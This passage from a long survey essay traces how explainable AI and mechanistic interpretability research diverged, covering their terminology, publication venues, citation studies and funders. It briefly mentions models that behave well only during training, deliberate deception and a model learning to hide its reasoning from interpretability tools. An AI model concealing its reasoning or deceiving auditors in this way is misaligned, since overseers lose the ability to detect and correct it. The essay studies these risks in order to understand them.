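They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had labeled one husky in snow a wolf and one wolf without snow a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations for the same photographs, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The study had no comparison group, so a few students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway, but the change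 is large.

In the vocabulary of explainable AI, a local, post hoc explanation showed that the model had called this husky a wolf because of the background. The students' trust in the model fell, as it should have. If the decision had affected someone, they would have had grounds to contest it.

A circuits researcher would start from the inside. The classifier received activations a_j from an early layer of Google's Inception network and computed

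score = Σ w_j a_j + b,

where a high score meant "wolf". Some of these activations presumably represented a feature such as "pale surface near the bottom", and training gave them positive weights because that feature separated the 20 photographs. The feature and its weights would form a small circuit. To test this account, the researcher could set those weights to zero and check whether the husky in the snow was still a "wolf".

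Nobody in the husky experiment studied the classifier's activations, and LIME found the fault with far less work. But a highlighted patch of snow cannot show whether the classifier responds to snow or to anything pale. Knowing what its activations respond to would help predict its answer for a husky on a white beach. Either investigation could fairly be called an "audit", but "deception" would be the wrong word for the fault because the classifier's mistakes were plainly visible.

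### How "explainable" overtook "interpretable"

"Interpretability" was the usual word in both communities' early reading, including Lipton's critique and Olah's articles. Berkouk and colleagues analysed more than 16,000 papers for the French data protection authority, CNIL, and found that the word gradually gave way to "explainable AI" and "XAI", whose use grew sharply from 2016.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, included only five papers from 2014 and three from 2015, but the number rose steadily from 2016. The low early numbers may partly reflect vocabulary, since researchers studied the subject before it had its current names. Jacovi (2023) collected 5,199 papers for *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* and also found that the terminology was much newer than the research.

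The older word, "interpretability", appeared in more papers over time, even as its share of a fast-growing literature fell. In the Web of Science database, *Unboxing the Black Box* found four works on "interpretable machine learning" from 2014 and 960 from 2024.

Jacovi's search also suggests how easily someone could overlook circuits research. A paper had to match at least two of its 20 keywords, which included "saliency", "local explanation" and "interpretability", but not "circuit" or "reverse engineering". A paper that mentioned only "mechanistic interpretability" would have matched just one, "interpretability", though it could still have entered the collection through citations or other people's lists.

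### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Olah added "mechanistic" to the older word to set circuits apart from saliency maps, but the label soon covered more than circuits. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings:

- The narrow technical meaning is research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network. Work on induction heads qualifies, because it explains which attention heads lead a model to continue "ABABA" with "B".
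- The broad technical meaning is any research on a model's internals. A probe that reads parts of speech from activations qualifies, even if nobody has tested whether the model uses that information.
- The narrow cultural meaning is research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community. Nanda's 2022 guide classed activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to a paper on ROME, a method for editing facts in language models. It classed ROME itself as not mechanistic, although ROME uses activation patching.
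- The broad cultural meaning is all interpretability research, especially on language models. Even a LIME explanation of a text classifier would count.

The ROME case is hard to explain by technique alone. In 2024 the computer scientist Jacob Andreas suspected that the distinction was mainly one of "the authors' social network". Saphra and Wiegreffe both published in NLP interpretability before the newer community arrived, so they describe it partly from outside. They also report that NLP researchers increasingly use the newer community's label for their own work.

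Some researchers want a stricter definition than any of these, requiring a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads would not qualify, because identifying them does not explain how the model recognizes that "ABABA" is a repeating pattern, or how attending to an earlier "B" leads it to predict "B".

### Usage in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about what "interpretable" and "explainable" mean. According to Zhong, some hold that an interpretable model can explain its outputs by default, some hold that explainable models are interpretable but interpretable models are not always explainable, and some treat the words as synonyms. Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models that people can follow directly. Under that definition, "mechanistic interpretability" is nearly a contradiction, because researchers mostly apply the term to networks that nobody designed to be understandable.

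Researchers also disagree on whether mechanistic interpretability belongs to explainable AI. *Unboxing the Black Box* includes it as a post hoc, model-specific approach. Williams and colleagues also include it, as a branch that serves theorists instead of the general public.

*Explain AI Models*, a tutorial at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, presented explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability as separate communities, along with a third, data-centric AI, which traces a model's behaviour to its training examples. The organizers thought the three differed more in perspective than in technique. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the same case, arguing that all three alter parts of a system, compute gradients and fit linear approximations.

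Afroogh and colleagues make a sharper distinction. They use "explainable AI" for post hoc explanations meant to build users' trust, and recommend research on models' internals as one of the things that should replace it. Whether circuits research counts as explainable AI therefore depends on whether one defines the field by what it explains or by whom it serves. The definition matters when someone claims that explainable AI has failed. Afroogh and colleagues more or less claim this, but their criticism does not apply to circuits research.

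Sharkey and colleagues call mechanistic interpretability one of three threads of interpretability research, alongside building models that are understandable from the start and explaining single decisions. Barez and colleagues also place it within interpretability, but they require that it study a model's internals and support a causal claim with an intervention. LIME, SHAP and saliency maps fall outside this definition, as does an ordinary probe unless someone uses the direction it finds to change what the model does.

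## Where did each community publish, and what followed from it?

For a few years both communities published in Distill, an online machine learning journal. In March 2020 it published *Zoom In*. The same year it published an article by Pascal Sturmfels and the inventors of SHAP, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, on how the choice of baseline changes the results of integrated gradients.

Distill stopped accepting submissions in 2021. Circuits researchers moved to a website run by Anthropic, and many other safety-motivated researchers were already posting their work on forums. Explainable AI researchers kept publishing at academic conferences and workshops.

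| Venue | Who judged the work | Usual time to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Distill | Editors and outside reviewers | One to four months, by its own estimate |
| Alignment Forum | Members, by voting and commenting | Immediate for members, up to three days for others |
| Transformer Circuits Thread | The research team at Anthropic | Whenever the team was ready |
| CHI | Human-computer interaction researchers | About eight months |
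| FAccT | Researchers in computing, law and social science | About five months |
| Explainable AI workshops | A small programme committee | A few months |

### An adapter for academic credit

Carter and Olah (2017) announced the journal *Distill* from Google Brain, in collaboration with OpenAI, DeepMind and others. They complained that no machine-learning venue specialized in interactive explanations, so this work often earned no academic credit. Nielsen (2017), writing in *Distill*, wanted readers to be able to work directly with a model inside an article. In one early example, readers could move the pointer over a diagram to see how a network shifted its attention across its memory.

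Distill's home page text, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, lists transparency as one of the journal's aims, so that people can understand machine learning and "safely control" it.

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes the research incentives Olah hoped to change. Employers hired and promoted machine-learning researchers for conference papers, which reviewers judged mostly by whether they set a new benchmark record. Someone who spent a year working out what a network had learned might have little to show an employer. Olah intended Distill as an "adapter" between this system and a different style of research. It would publish visualizations and explanations but look enough like an ordinary journal for people to take the work seriously and cite it.

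He also hoped to attract neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to study circuits and would find experiments much easier to run on artificial networks.

### How Distill reviewed articles

Distill's reviewers used a worksheet to score each article from 1 to 5 on the importance of its contribution, its writing, its diagrams and the evidence for each claim. They also scored how critically the article discussed its limitations and how easily someone could replicate or refute its results. A better explanation of something already known counted as a contribution. The worksheet had no score for beating a benchmark or helping users, so a careful study of a few neurons could score well.

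Reviewers for the journal Distill wrote their comments on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and Distill made them public when it published the article. Readers could raise further objections on GitHub. If the authors ignored a serious one, Distill could display it in the article's margin.

Distill warned authors that an article commonly took 100 hours or more. Sam Greydanus, who describes writing for the journal in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (2020), had to delete everything and start again a couple of times. Distill (2018) estimated that its unpaid editors could spend 20 to 80 hours mentoring authors on a single article.

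By August 2018 the journal had published 12 papers, which averaged 23 citations each. That average would have put it in the top 2 percent of academic journals, though the editors admitted that the comparison was unfair, because a journal that publishes very little can more easily limit itself to papers that people will cite. More than a million people had visited the site. Some articles linked to notebooks where readers could rerun the code and try their own experiments, and about 3 percent of those articles' viewers opened one.

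The journal had ties to human-computer interaction, the field that produced explainable AI's user studies. Its steering committee included people who worked on user interfaces, and in 2018 the journal appointed Arvind Satyanarayan, Olah's co-author on *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, as an editor. He came from data visualization and human-computer interaction, and the editors hoped to publish more work from that field.

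They also worried that their high standards discouraged authors from sharing early results. The Circuits thread, which began two years later, was partly an experiment in faster publication. It consisted of short articles and critical commentary, and anyone could suggest a contribution in an open chat channel. Earlier authors in the thread decided what to include, and an uninvolved editor settled disagreements.

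Some of the commentary came from the kind of scientists Olah had hoped to attract. One article reported that all 30 curve-related features in a layer of InceptionV1 were in one of the layer's four parallel branches. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, two neuroscientists at the University of Edinburgh, Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, saw a close parallel between this arrangement and the separate pathways of the human cortex.

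### Why the editors stopped

In July 2021 the editors announced a one-year break and said that they might extend it indefinitely, which they did. Distill (2021) gave several reasons:

- They no longer believed in the adapter. Open-minded institutions would take a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and conservative ones had not changed their minds because of Distill.
- A shortage of venues was not the main obstacle. Few people had both the scientific and the design skills for such articles, or enough time to write them.
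- Editors had to coach authors and then decide whether to reject them. An editor who had spent dozens of hours on an article had often done enough to be a co-author, but a co-author could not judge it independently.
- Editors wrote a noticeable share of the articles, which some critics took as a sign of corruption. Distill held back several editors' articles for this reason, even though the editors thought readers would have valued them.
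- Several volunteers had burned out, and reviewing had become slow.

The editors were well placed to judge the last three points, but they offered no data for the first, such as whether Distill authors had found it easier to get jobs. The 2018 citation figures suggest that the adapter had worked in one respect, since researchers did cite the articles. But Olah had wanted people to be able to build careers on this kind of work, and citations alone don't show that they could.

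Distill's editors advised authors to publish on their own websites or submit to venues such as VISxAI, a workshop on visualization for explainable AI. Most Distill articles had several authors, often from different institutions, and the journal gave them a neutral place to publish. The editors noted that if an article appeared on one organization's blog, people might see it as that organization's work, and outsiders might be less willing to collaborate. They thought a separate website for each article would solve this.

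### Publishing on a company website

Circuits research moved to a company website anyway. Five months after the announcement, Olah and his colleagues at Anthropic started the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which they presented as a successor to the Distill thread. They continued to publish interactive articles and added less finished material, including exercises, notes on their software and videos they called "very rough informal talks". According to a copy of the page kept by Longterm Wiki, the thread still carried short research updates in November 2025.

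On its own website, the team could publish a half-finished idea without making it look like a journal article, which dealt with the worry from 2018 about early results. But the team no longer had an independent editor who could reject an article or insist that it cite earlier work. Distill's reviewers had scored articles on whether they cited relevant research. The team could still ask outsiders for comments but did not have to satisfy them.

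### The Alignment Forum

Another venue, the AI Alignment Forum, opened on 29 October 2018 after two months of public testing (Habryka, 2018, *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*). Oliver Habryka was the lead developer of LessWrong, a discussion site where many people interested in AI risk wrote. The LessWrong team built the new forum because they wanted a single place for technical research on alignment.

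The forum's founders considered a journal or conference instead. *Welcome & FAQ!*, published shortly before the forum turned three, explains that they preferred immediate publication and let readers rate one another's work, a system they compared to peer review. By then several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments.

Anyone could read the Alignment Forum, but only its 50 to 100 members could post without review. Members could also promote other people's posts from LessWrong. Even someone who did excellent professional work on alignment might not qualify for membership. Non-members could submit a post, which appeared on LessWrong immediately, and the forum's staff decided within three days whether to accept it. If they rejected it, they gave the author at least a one-sentence explanation.

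A survey of 34 early users gives some idea of what they wanted to read. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave 4.4 to new theoretical research on alignment and 4.2 to the kind of machine-learning research done by safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. Interesting new technical ideas that were clearly unrelated to alignment got 2.2. Even a well-designed experiment on how people use apartment price predictions would probably have interested them little.

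Interpretability was not central to the forum at first either. The forum's four recommended introductions covered other approaches to alignment, and a reader later complained that they omitted interpretability.

The forum let its users discuss ideas quickly. Hubinger's account of Olah's views drew replies from Olah and from Gabriel Goh, who used a comment to propose a definition of a faithful interpretation. The same exchange would have taken months in a journal. But academics could easily miss a definition posted in a comment under a blog post. Voting is also a weak check on errors, because it measures how much members value a post, and members who share the same assumptions may all overlook the same mistake.

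### CHI, FAccT and the workshops

Reviewers at CHI wanted evidence about people, and in 2020 the conference published Kaur and colleagues' study of data scientists and Liao and colleagues' interviews at IBM. FAccT, which brought computer scientists together with lawyers and social scientists, published Mittelstadt and colleagues' comparison of explanations with scientific models, and Bhatt and colleagues' interviews about who received explanations in practice. A weight-by-weight account of a curve detector involves no users or affected people, so it was not an obvious fit for either venue.

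These conferences could be slow to publish. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues first released their apartment experiments as a preprint in 2018, and CHI published them in 2021. Other researchers could read and cite the preprint in the meantime, so the delay hurt the paper's formal recognition more than its readership.

Workshops were faster and accepted shorter, less complete papers. Lipton first presented his critique of "interpretability" at one, and Adebayo and colleagues reported early results of their randomization tests at another, months before the full paper. Authors could usually publish a longer version elsewhere, so they had less reason to wait for a polished result. Workshops resembled the forum in accepting unfinished work, but a committee read the papers first.

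Language researchers had their own venues. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that BlackboxNLP, first held in 2018, immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020 the ACL's main conference added a track for interpretability and analysis. So when circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, some reviewers had already spent years studying probes, attention patterns and individual neurons.

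Few safety-motivated interpretability researchers submitted work to academic venues. One deterrent was the ACL's preprint policy, which it has since changed. Some people in the alignment community also argued against publishing interpretability research at all, because it might help others build more capable AI. Others wanted more contact with academics.

### What each side missed

Saphra and Wiegreffe write that until mid-2023, most mechanistic interpretability research appeared on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and rarely even on the preprint server arXiv. Many NLP interpretability researchers didn't know that this community existed. Mechanistic researchers may have taken NLP researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest. Each group could have formed a poor opinion of the other simply because it didn't read the places where the other published.

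Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their reading lists on language models with work from 2021 or 2022, which passed the divide between the two communities on to newcomers. A student who followed one of these guides could easily try a probing experiment without learning why probes need a random baseline. NLP researchers later complained publicly that the newer community was reinventing their methods.

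Distill's articles were also easier to find and track than forum posts. Google Scholar listed them, and each had a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers and databases use to track citations. Forum posts and comments normally have no DOI. A scholar who knows of a post or comment can still cite it, but its author may get no credit for the citation in the databases that universities consult.

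Mechanistic researchers have since moved closer to ordinary academic publishing. They began to appear at the main machine-learning conferences in 2023 and organized a workshop at one of them, ICML, in 2024. However, they still rarely used the specialist NLP venues.

In 2026 alignment researchers announced *The Alignment Journal*, a peer-reviewed journal that requires authors to post their papers on a standard preprint server, which should make the papers easier to find. The editors plan to decline interpretability papers that describe what researchers found in a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish, so the journal would not replace Distill as a venue for purely descriptive circuits articles. They are also unlikely for now to review research on human-AI interaction, such as a typical CHI user study.

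### What the publication data show

If the communities read and published in different places, the separation should appear in records of papers, citations and co-authors. Four studies have examined such records, but each covers only part of the question.

Jacovi's keyword search could easily miss circuits research, because a paper's title or abstract had to contain two terms from a list that left out "circuit". The search found 3,101 of the 5,199 explainable AI papers in the collection, which runs to the end of 2022. The rest came from other people's reading lists and from following citations.

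Distill articles posed another obstacle because they have no traditional abstracts, as the ML Anthology, a catalogue of machine-learning papers, notes in its entry for *Zoom In*. If the database had no abstract from another source, the keywords could match only the title. "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" contains none of the keywords, and "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" contains one. "Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines", by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, also contains just one, although the article is plainly research on explainable AI. A Distill article's absence from the collection therefore does not show that explainable AI researchers ignored it.

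Jacovi's data are more informative about explainable AI itself. Within the field, computer scientists cited psychology papers more often than psychologists cited computer science papers. Medical researchers, however, cited computer science papers more often than computer scientists cited medical ones, which suggests that medical researchers mostly borrowed methods from computer science.

Berkouk and colleagues found that most of the leading authors in explainable AI had come to it from outside deep learning. Of the 100 most-cited authors in AI as a whole, only 10 appeared anywhere in the study's explainable AI data, and one had helped write any of the 100 most-cited publications on explainable AI.

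They infer a division of labour in which core AI researchers improve models, while explainable AI researchers deal with demands from regulators, users and the public. They think this protects AI development from criticism, though they stress that nobody has to intend it. They have good evidence that the groups differ, but the protective role is an interpretation. The figure of 10 authors also lacks a comparison, since very few of the most-cited AI authors may have worked on circuits either.

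The finding helps explain why the communities chose different venues. Researchers from medicine or human-computer interaction already had conferences and colleagues in those fields. Olah and his collaborators came from deep-learning laboratories, where the usual venues rewarded better benchmark scores, so they had more reason to start a new venue.

Cunningham and Greene (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, mapped citations within explainable AI and the research around it. They started from Jacovi's collection and added every paper that cited, or was cited by, more than one paper in it. The resulting network had 20,604 papers and 306,668 citations. An algorithm divided it into research areas according to which papers cited each other. For each pair of areas, the researchers calculated

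p = citations from area A to area B / (papers in A × papers in B).

Two areas with 50 papers each have 2,500 possible citations from the first to the second. If 25 of them exist, p, the share of possible citations that exist, is 1 percent. Cunningham and Greene predicted p from how similar the two areas' texts were and how similar their citations to other areas were. They reported a knowledge gap where the actual p fell well below the prediction.

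They found gaps between counterfactual explanations and several areas of computer vision, and between visualization research and work on adversarial examples. Some applications were almost isolated, including the diagnosis of COVID-19 from chest images and the study of soil and water. Recent work also drew relatively little on the older statistics and psychology behind the field. Explainable AI was therefore far from a single community whose members all read each other's work. A low citation rate between explainable AI and circuits research would mean little unless it was low even compared with the rates between groups within explainable AI.

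Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied the related split between AI safety and AI ethics. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 conferences, including FAccT but not CHI. They then used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that concerned safety, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scored 0.75 and counted as mixed.

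They then examined who had written papers with whom, using only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set. They report that 83.1 percent of co-authorship ties were within safety or within ethics. Random ties between two groups of equal size would give about 50 percent. For safety researchers the figure was 73.5 percent, and for ethics researchers 68.2 percent. These numbers imply that for every 100 ties between the groups, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, since

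(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) ≈ 0.831.

This calculation allows only two groups, but Roytburg and Miller classed 51 percent of these authors as mixed. They must have either left the mixed authors out or assigned each of them to one side. If they left them out, the 83.1 percent describes ties among only the other 49 percent.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 percent, so most of the concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people have very many co-authors. The result is therefore only limited evidence that contact between the groups is fragile.

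The study's ethics and safety groups overlap with explainable AI and safety-motivated interpretability but are much broader. It places transparency under ethics and interpretability under safety, and identifies the two topics as a promising area for cooperation because both deal with opaque models. It does not report separate figures for either topic, and it leaves out preprints and forums, where mechanistic interpretability researchers published most of their work until 2023.

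None of the four studies counts how often papers on explainable AI and papers on mechanistic interpretability cite each other, so none measures this split directly. Cunningham and Greene have published their data, and their rule for adding papers should have included at least some circuits articles, because those articles cite early work on saliency maps. Somebody could label the circuits articles and compare the citation rate between them and explainable AI papers with the rates between other areas. Forum posts would still be missing, so the count would be most reliable for the Distill years and for the period after 2023.

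## Who paid for the research?

Distill's editors worked without pay, but researchers in both fields had funding. In the United States, explainable AI received public money through programmes meant to help people trust AI systems. Companies paid the first researchers in safety-motivated interpretability, and grants for that work stayed small until 2022.

### DARPA and its military users

The US defence research agency DARPA published its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, on 10 August 2016, and work began in May 2017. Eleven teams developed explainable systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory handled the evaluation.

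DARPA budgeted $11.1 million for the programme in fiscal year 2017. *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) lists $17.4 million for 2018 and $18.8 million for 2019, for a three-year total of about $47.4 million. The agency also asked for $26.05 million for 2020. It may have received less, since it had originally asked for $22 million for 2019, more than the $18.8 million later listed. One contractor, Charles River Analytics, said its four-year contract was worth close to $8 million. Its team, which included two universities and a cognitive engineering firm, worked on causal models.

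DARPA wanted developers, users and senior leaders to feel confident enough to deploy AI in military systems. It complained that most machine-learning systems gave either no explanations or ones that were too detailed or meant nothing to users.

In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha stated the aim more carefully: users should understand AI systems and trust them "appropriately", which includes distrusting a system when it is wrong. Appropriate trust matters because explanations can also lead people to accept wrong answers, as Bansal and colleagues found.

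For 2018, DARPA planned three prototypes: a neural network modified to be easier to interpret, a causal model with a more interpretable structure, and a separate model that would explain an existing black box. It was therefore paying for both inherently interpretable models and post hoc explanations before Rudin criticized the latter in 2019.

The agency had a separate safety programme, Assured Autonomy, with $15.7 million in 2018 and $17.5 million in 2019. Its researchers worked on formal verification and on monitors to detect when a system's surroundings no longer resembled its training data. Olah's approach to safety did not fit well into either programme, since he was neither trying to explain decisions to users nor offering formal proofs.

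### Fairness grants and company research

In 2019 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon each promised up to $10 million over three years for research on fairness in AI, the engineering society ASME reported in *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*. The first proposals were due that June (NSF, 2019). Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021) describes a first group of projects in 2020, a second in 2021 and plans for a third in 2022. The 2022 group could receive up to $9.5 million, according to the NSF.

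The NSF argued that society would accept AI on a large scale only if people could show that it was trustworthy. It listed several requirements for this, including explainability, fairness, transparency and inclusivity. The $20 million is therefore an upper limit on what this programme spent on explainable AI, and the true figure is probably much lower.

Companies also paid for explainable AI by employing its researchers. Been Kim worked on her tests of saliency maps at Google, and IBM researchers interviewed the company's designers about users' questions. Companies wanted the results for practical reasons, such as debugging their own models.

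### Payrolls and investors

Olah worked successively at Google Brain, OpenAI and Anthropic, which paid for salaries and computing time that don't appear in lists of grants. Grant totals therefore understate what safety-motivated interpretability cost, especially before 2022.

Anthropic announced in May 2021 that it had raised $124 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longtime donor to AI risk research, led the round. The investors also included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker. In April 2022 Anthropic announced another $580 million, in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Anthropic needed this money both to train large models and to study them, so only part of it paid for interpretability.

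### The Distill prize

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, made a small grant in this area years before it funded circuits research directly. In March 2017 it gave $25,000 towards a prize for clear explanations of machine learning (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The prize had an initial endowment of $125,000, enough for twelve awards at the planned $10,000 each. According to Distill, the other donors were Olah, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, Google's Jeff Dean and the AI company DeepMind.

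Open Philanthropy hoped the prize would encourage a culture of "deeply and fully understanding" machine-learning systems, which might reduce unwanted side effects. It also wanted to meet researchers who wrote clearly, because they might be open to thinking about the risks of advanced AI. It thought the prize might eventually improve interpretability, but this was "not a major consideration", according to a copy of the grant page in Longterm Wiki's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*. The grant is therefore poor evidence that Open Philanthropy was trying to start a new school of interpretability in 2017.

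### The 2021 request for proposals

Open Philanthropy made its most direct attempt to expand the field in October 2021, when its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered up to $1 million per project over as many as two years. Anyone could apply, including people unaffiliated with a university or company. Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal ran the competition, and Olah wrote the section on interpretability.

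Olah, in *Interpretability*, divided safety problems into known and unknown ones. Developers can test for a problem they expect and train the model to avoid it. They have no such plan for problems that nobody has thought of, or for a model that behaves well only during training. Programmers catch unexpected faults in ordinary software partly by reading the code, and Olah wanted researchers to make this possible for neural networks. He set out six requirements:

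- The research should connect a network's weights to algorithms that people can understand.
- A rigorous account of a small part is better than a less rigorous account of a whole model.
- The methods must be able to find algorithms that nobody anticipated, without assuming beforehand what the network computes.
- They should work on standard, widely used networks.
- They should have a plausible path to a complete account.
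- With enough human effort, they should plausibly scale to a complete account, so the work must not grow exponentially with the size of the model.

None of these requirements concerns users. LIME fails the first because it doesn't use the model's weights. Concept activation vectors do poorly on the third because someone has to choose the concept.

Olah suggested three ways to show that someone had fully understood a network. The first works like a proof by induction. Researchers assume their account of the neurons in one layer is correct, show that the weights then produce the behavior they claim for the next layer, and repeat this for every layer. The second is to give a theory that explains every weight, including, for example, why a car detector has positive weights for wheels at the bottom. The third is to write a working copy of the network by hand without consulting the original. According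 to Olah, researchers had roughly achieved all three for curve circuits, but nobody had done so for a whole non-trivial network.

He also gave hypothetical examples of success. In one, researchers discover that most of a language model consists of a few large families of neurons, one of which stores facts. In another, they find that 0.1 percent of a model handles social reasoning, so an auditor checking for deliberate deception would know where to look. Either discovery would reduce how much of a network people have to read.

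Researchers had seen simplifications like this on a smaller scale. Many early neurons in image networks are rotated copies of each other, and Olah estimated that recognizing such patterns could simplify a circuit by a factor of up to 50. But a language model with 100 billion parameters has two million times as many as the largest circuit anyone had reverse-engineered, so a 50-fold simplification would still leave it 40,000 times as large.

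Many of Olah's examples would have interested fairness researchers too. In CLIP, researchers had found neurons related to religion, disability, pregnancy and mental health, while studies of bias usually concentrated on a few categories such as race and gender. Olah also described an auditor who finds that a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron. The auditor would probably conclude that the model is biased. The connection would be much harder to interpret if one neuron responded to wheels, women and trees, and the next to cars, nurses and waterfalls. Olah treated bias, which researchers could already study in existing models, as a stand-in for a wider class of safety problems.

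### Paul Christiano's comments

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021), a week after the request appeared. He feared that a powerful AI might deliberately do something destructive that nobody wanted, and thought a reasonably complete account of its reasoning would probably give people warning. He was much more optimistic about mechanistic interpretability than he had been four years earlier, and credited Olah with championing it.

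Christiano wanted to focus even more than Olah on small parts of networks. He argued that researchers almost never understood any part well, so it was too early to worry about methods that scale. He thought that if people learned to do the work reliably, they could probably automate the steps and apply them cheaply to the largest models. He would change his mind if researchers studied many small circuits and neither found the work getting easier nor learned anything general.

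The result he liked best was the handwritten curve circuit. Setting the activations of the original curve neurons to zero had lowered the network's accuracy by 3.3 percent, and replacing them with the handwritten version recovered about half of the loss. Christiano thought that replacing part of a network without making it worse was the right goal, but he had several doubts about this experiment:

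- The test was small enough that the recovery could have been partly noise.
- Setting neurons to zero may do unusual damage. A crude substitute that merely got their general level of activity right might then recover half of the loss without anyone understanding the circuit.
- Curve detectors may be among the easiest neurons to understand, so success with them could say little about a neuron picked at random.

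Christiano suggested that newcomers finish this work before moving on to another neuron. They could replace a neuron with any efficient program they understood, instead of copying the network's structure weight by weight, and should repeatedly compare the two versions to find their mistakes. These suggestions seem sensible, since building a replacement that matches the original is a much harder test than writing a convincing description. Christiano stressed that he was not an expert and had almost no first-hand experience of interpretability research.

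He also warned that if developers use interpretability tools during training to penalize a model for appearing to have certain thoughts, the model will learn to hide them. He still expected the tools to be useful as a warning, and thought a model would have great difficulty hiding its reasoning if it weren't penalized this way.

### Who received the money

Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists the resulting awards. Good Ventures is the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and pays for many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. The April 2022 awards total $16.6 million, as updated in May 2025. Open Philanthropy originally published a total of $14.5 million. The awards cover several areas of alignment research, with no separate total for interpretability.

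All six interpretability researchers on the current list had university posts: David Bau, Eugene Belilovsky, Ruth Fong, Surya Ganguli, Roger Grosse and Yonatan Belinkov. None of them had worked on Olah's team, and Belinkov was well known in NLP interpretability. The competition, whose interpretability section Olah had written, therefore funded academics outside the group that started circuits research.

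| Funder | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | $47.4 million | Fiscal years 2017 to 2019 | Explainable AI for military users |
| NSF and Amazon | About $20 million | Awards from 2020 to 2022 | Fairness in AI, including explainability |
| Open Philanthropy and four other donors | $125,000 | 2017 | Distill prize |
| Open Philanthropy | About $1.2 million | May 2018 | Fellowships for seven doctoral students |
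| Open Philanthropy | About $2.3 million | May 2019 | Fellowships for eight doctoral students |
| Open Philanthropy | $16.6 million | April 2022 | Alignment projects, including interpretability |
| Open Philanthropy | $562,128 | 2022 | Bau's research on large language models |

Open Philanthropy had already supported people who worked on feature attribution. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) lists Fong, then a doctoral student at Oxford, among seven fellows chosen from more than 180 applicants. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019) lists Julius Adebayo, lead author of the randomization tests, and Pratyusha Kalluri, a Stanford student who hoped that work on interpretability and related topics could contribute to a "more radical and equitable AI future". That aim is closer to AI ethics than to the control of advanced systems.

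The fellowships funded students, who could choose their own topics and change them later. According to the application guidance on Coefficient Giving's website, students could propose research that the funder considered directly valuable, or show that they reasoned carefully about how their work related to catastrophic risks from AI. A student working on saliency maps could therefore qualify without joining the circuits programme.

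This money did not pay for the full paper on randomization tests, which Adebayo and colleagues released in October 2018, seven months before the funder announced his fellowship. The fellowship may have supported his later work on finding faults with explanations, which appeared in 2020 and 2022.

### Did the funders cause the split?

Research on explainable AI began before DARPA funded it. Lipton's critique of the field dates from June 2016, two months before DARPA called for proposals and almost a year before the teams started work. DARPA may still have changed the field considerably, since the name "explainable AI" caught on soon after the programme's launch. But twelve teams can account for only a small part of the literature that Berkouk and colleagues analysed. If DARPA influenced most of its authors, it probably did so by making the subject prominent rather than by paying them.

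Circuits research also came before the large grants. Olah's team published *Zoom In* in March 2020, 14 months before Anthropic announced its first investment and 25 months before Open Philanthropy's awards. In the 2021 request, Olah could point applicants to a series of finished circuits articles. Anthropic's investors paid for the move to language models, and Open Philanthropy helped more people join an existing programme.

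Employers are harder to rule out as a cause of the split, because they paid for the research from the start. If OpenAI had not been willing to support an interpretability team, Olah might have had to choose research that suited ordinary conferences or a public funder's priorities. The split would then have depended on OpenAI's support, but that support doesn't explain why he wanted to study circuits.

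Funders may also have widened the gap after it opened. DARPA judged explanations by their effect on users, while Olah asked applicants to recover algorithms from weights, so a project designed for one would usually have needed major changes to suit the other. But Open Philanthropy funded researchers on both sides of the divide. It supported Fong and Adebayo as students and gave Fong another award when she was at Princeton.

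### Funding in 2025 and 2026

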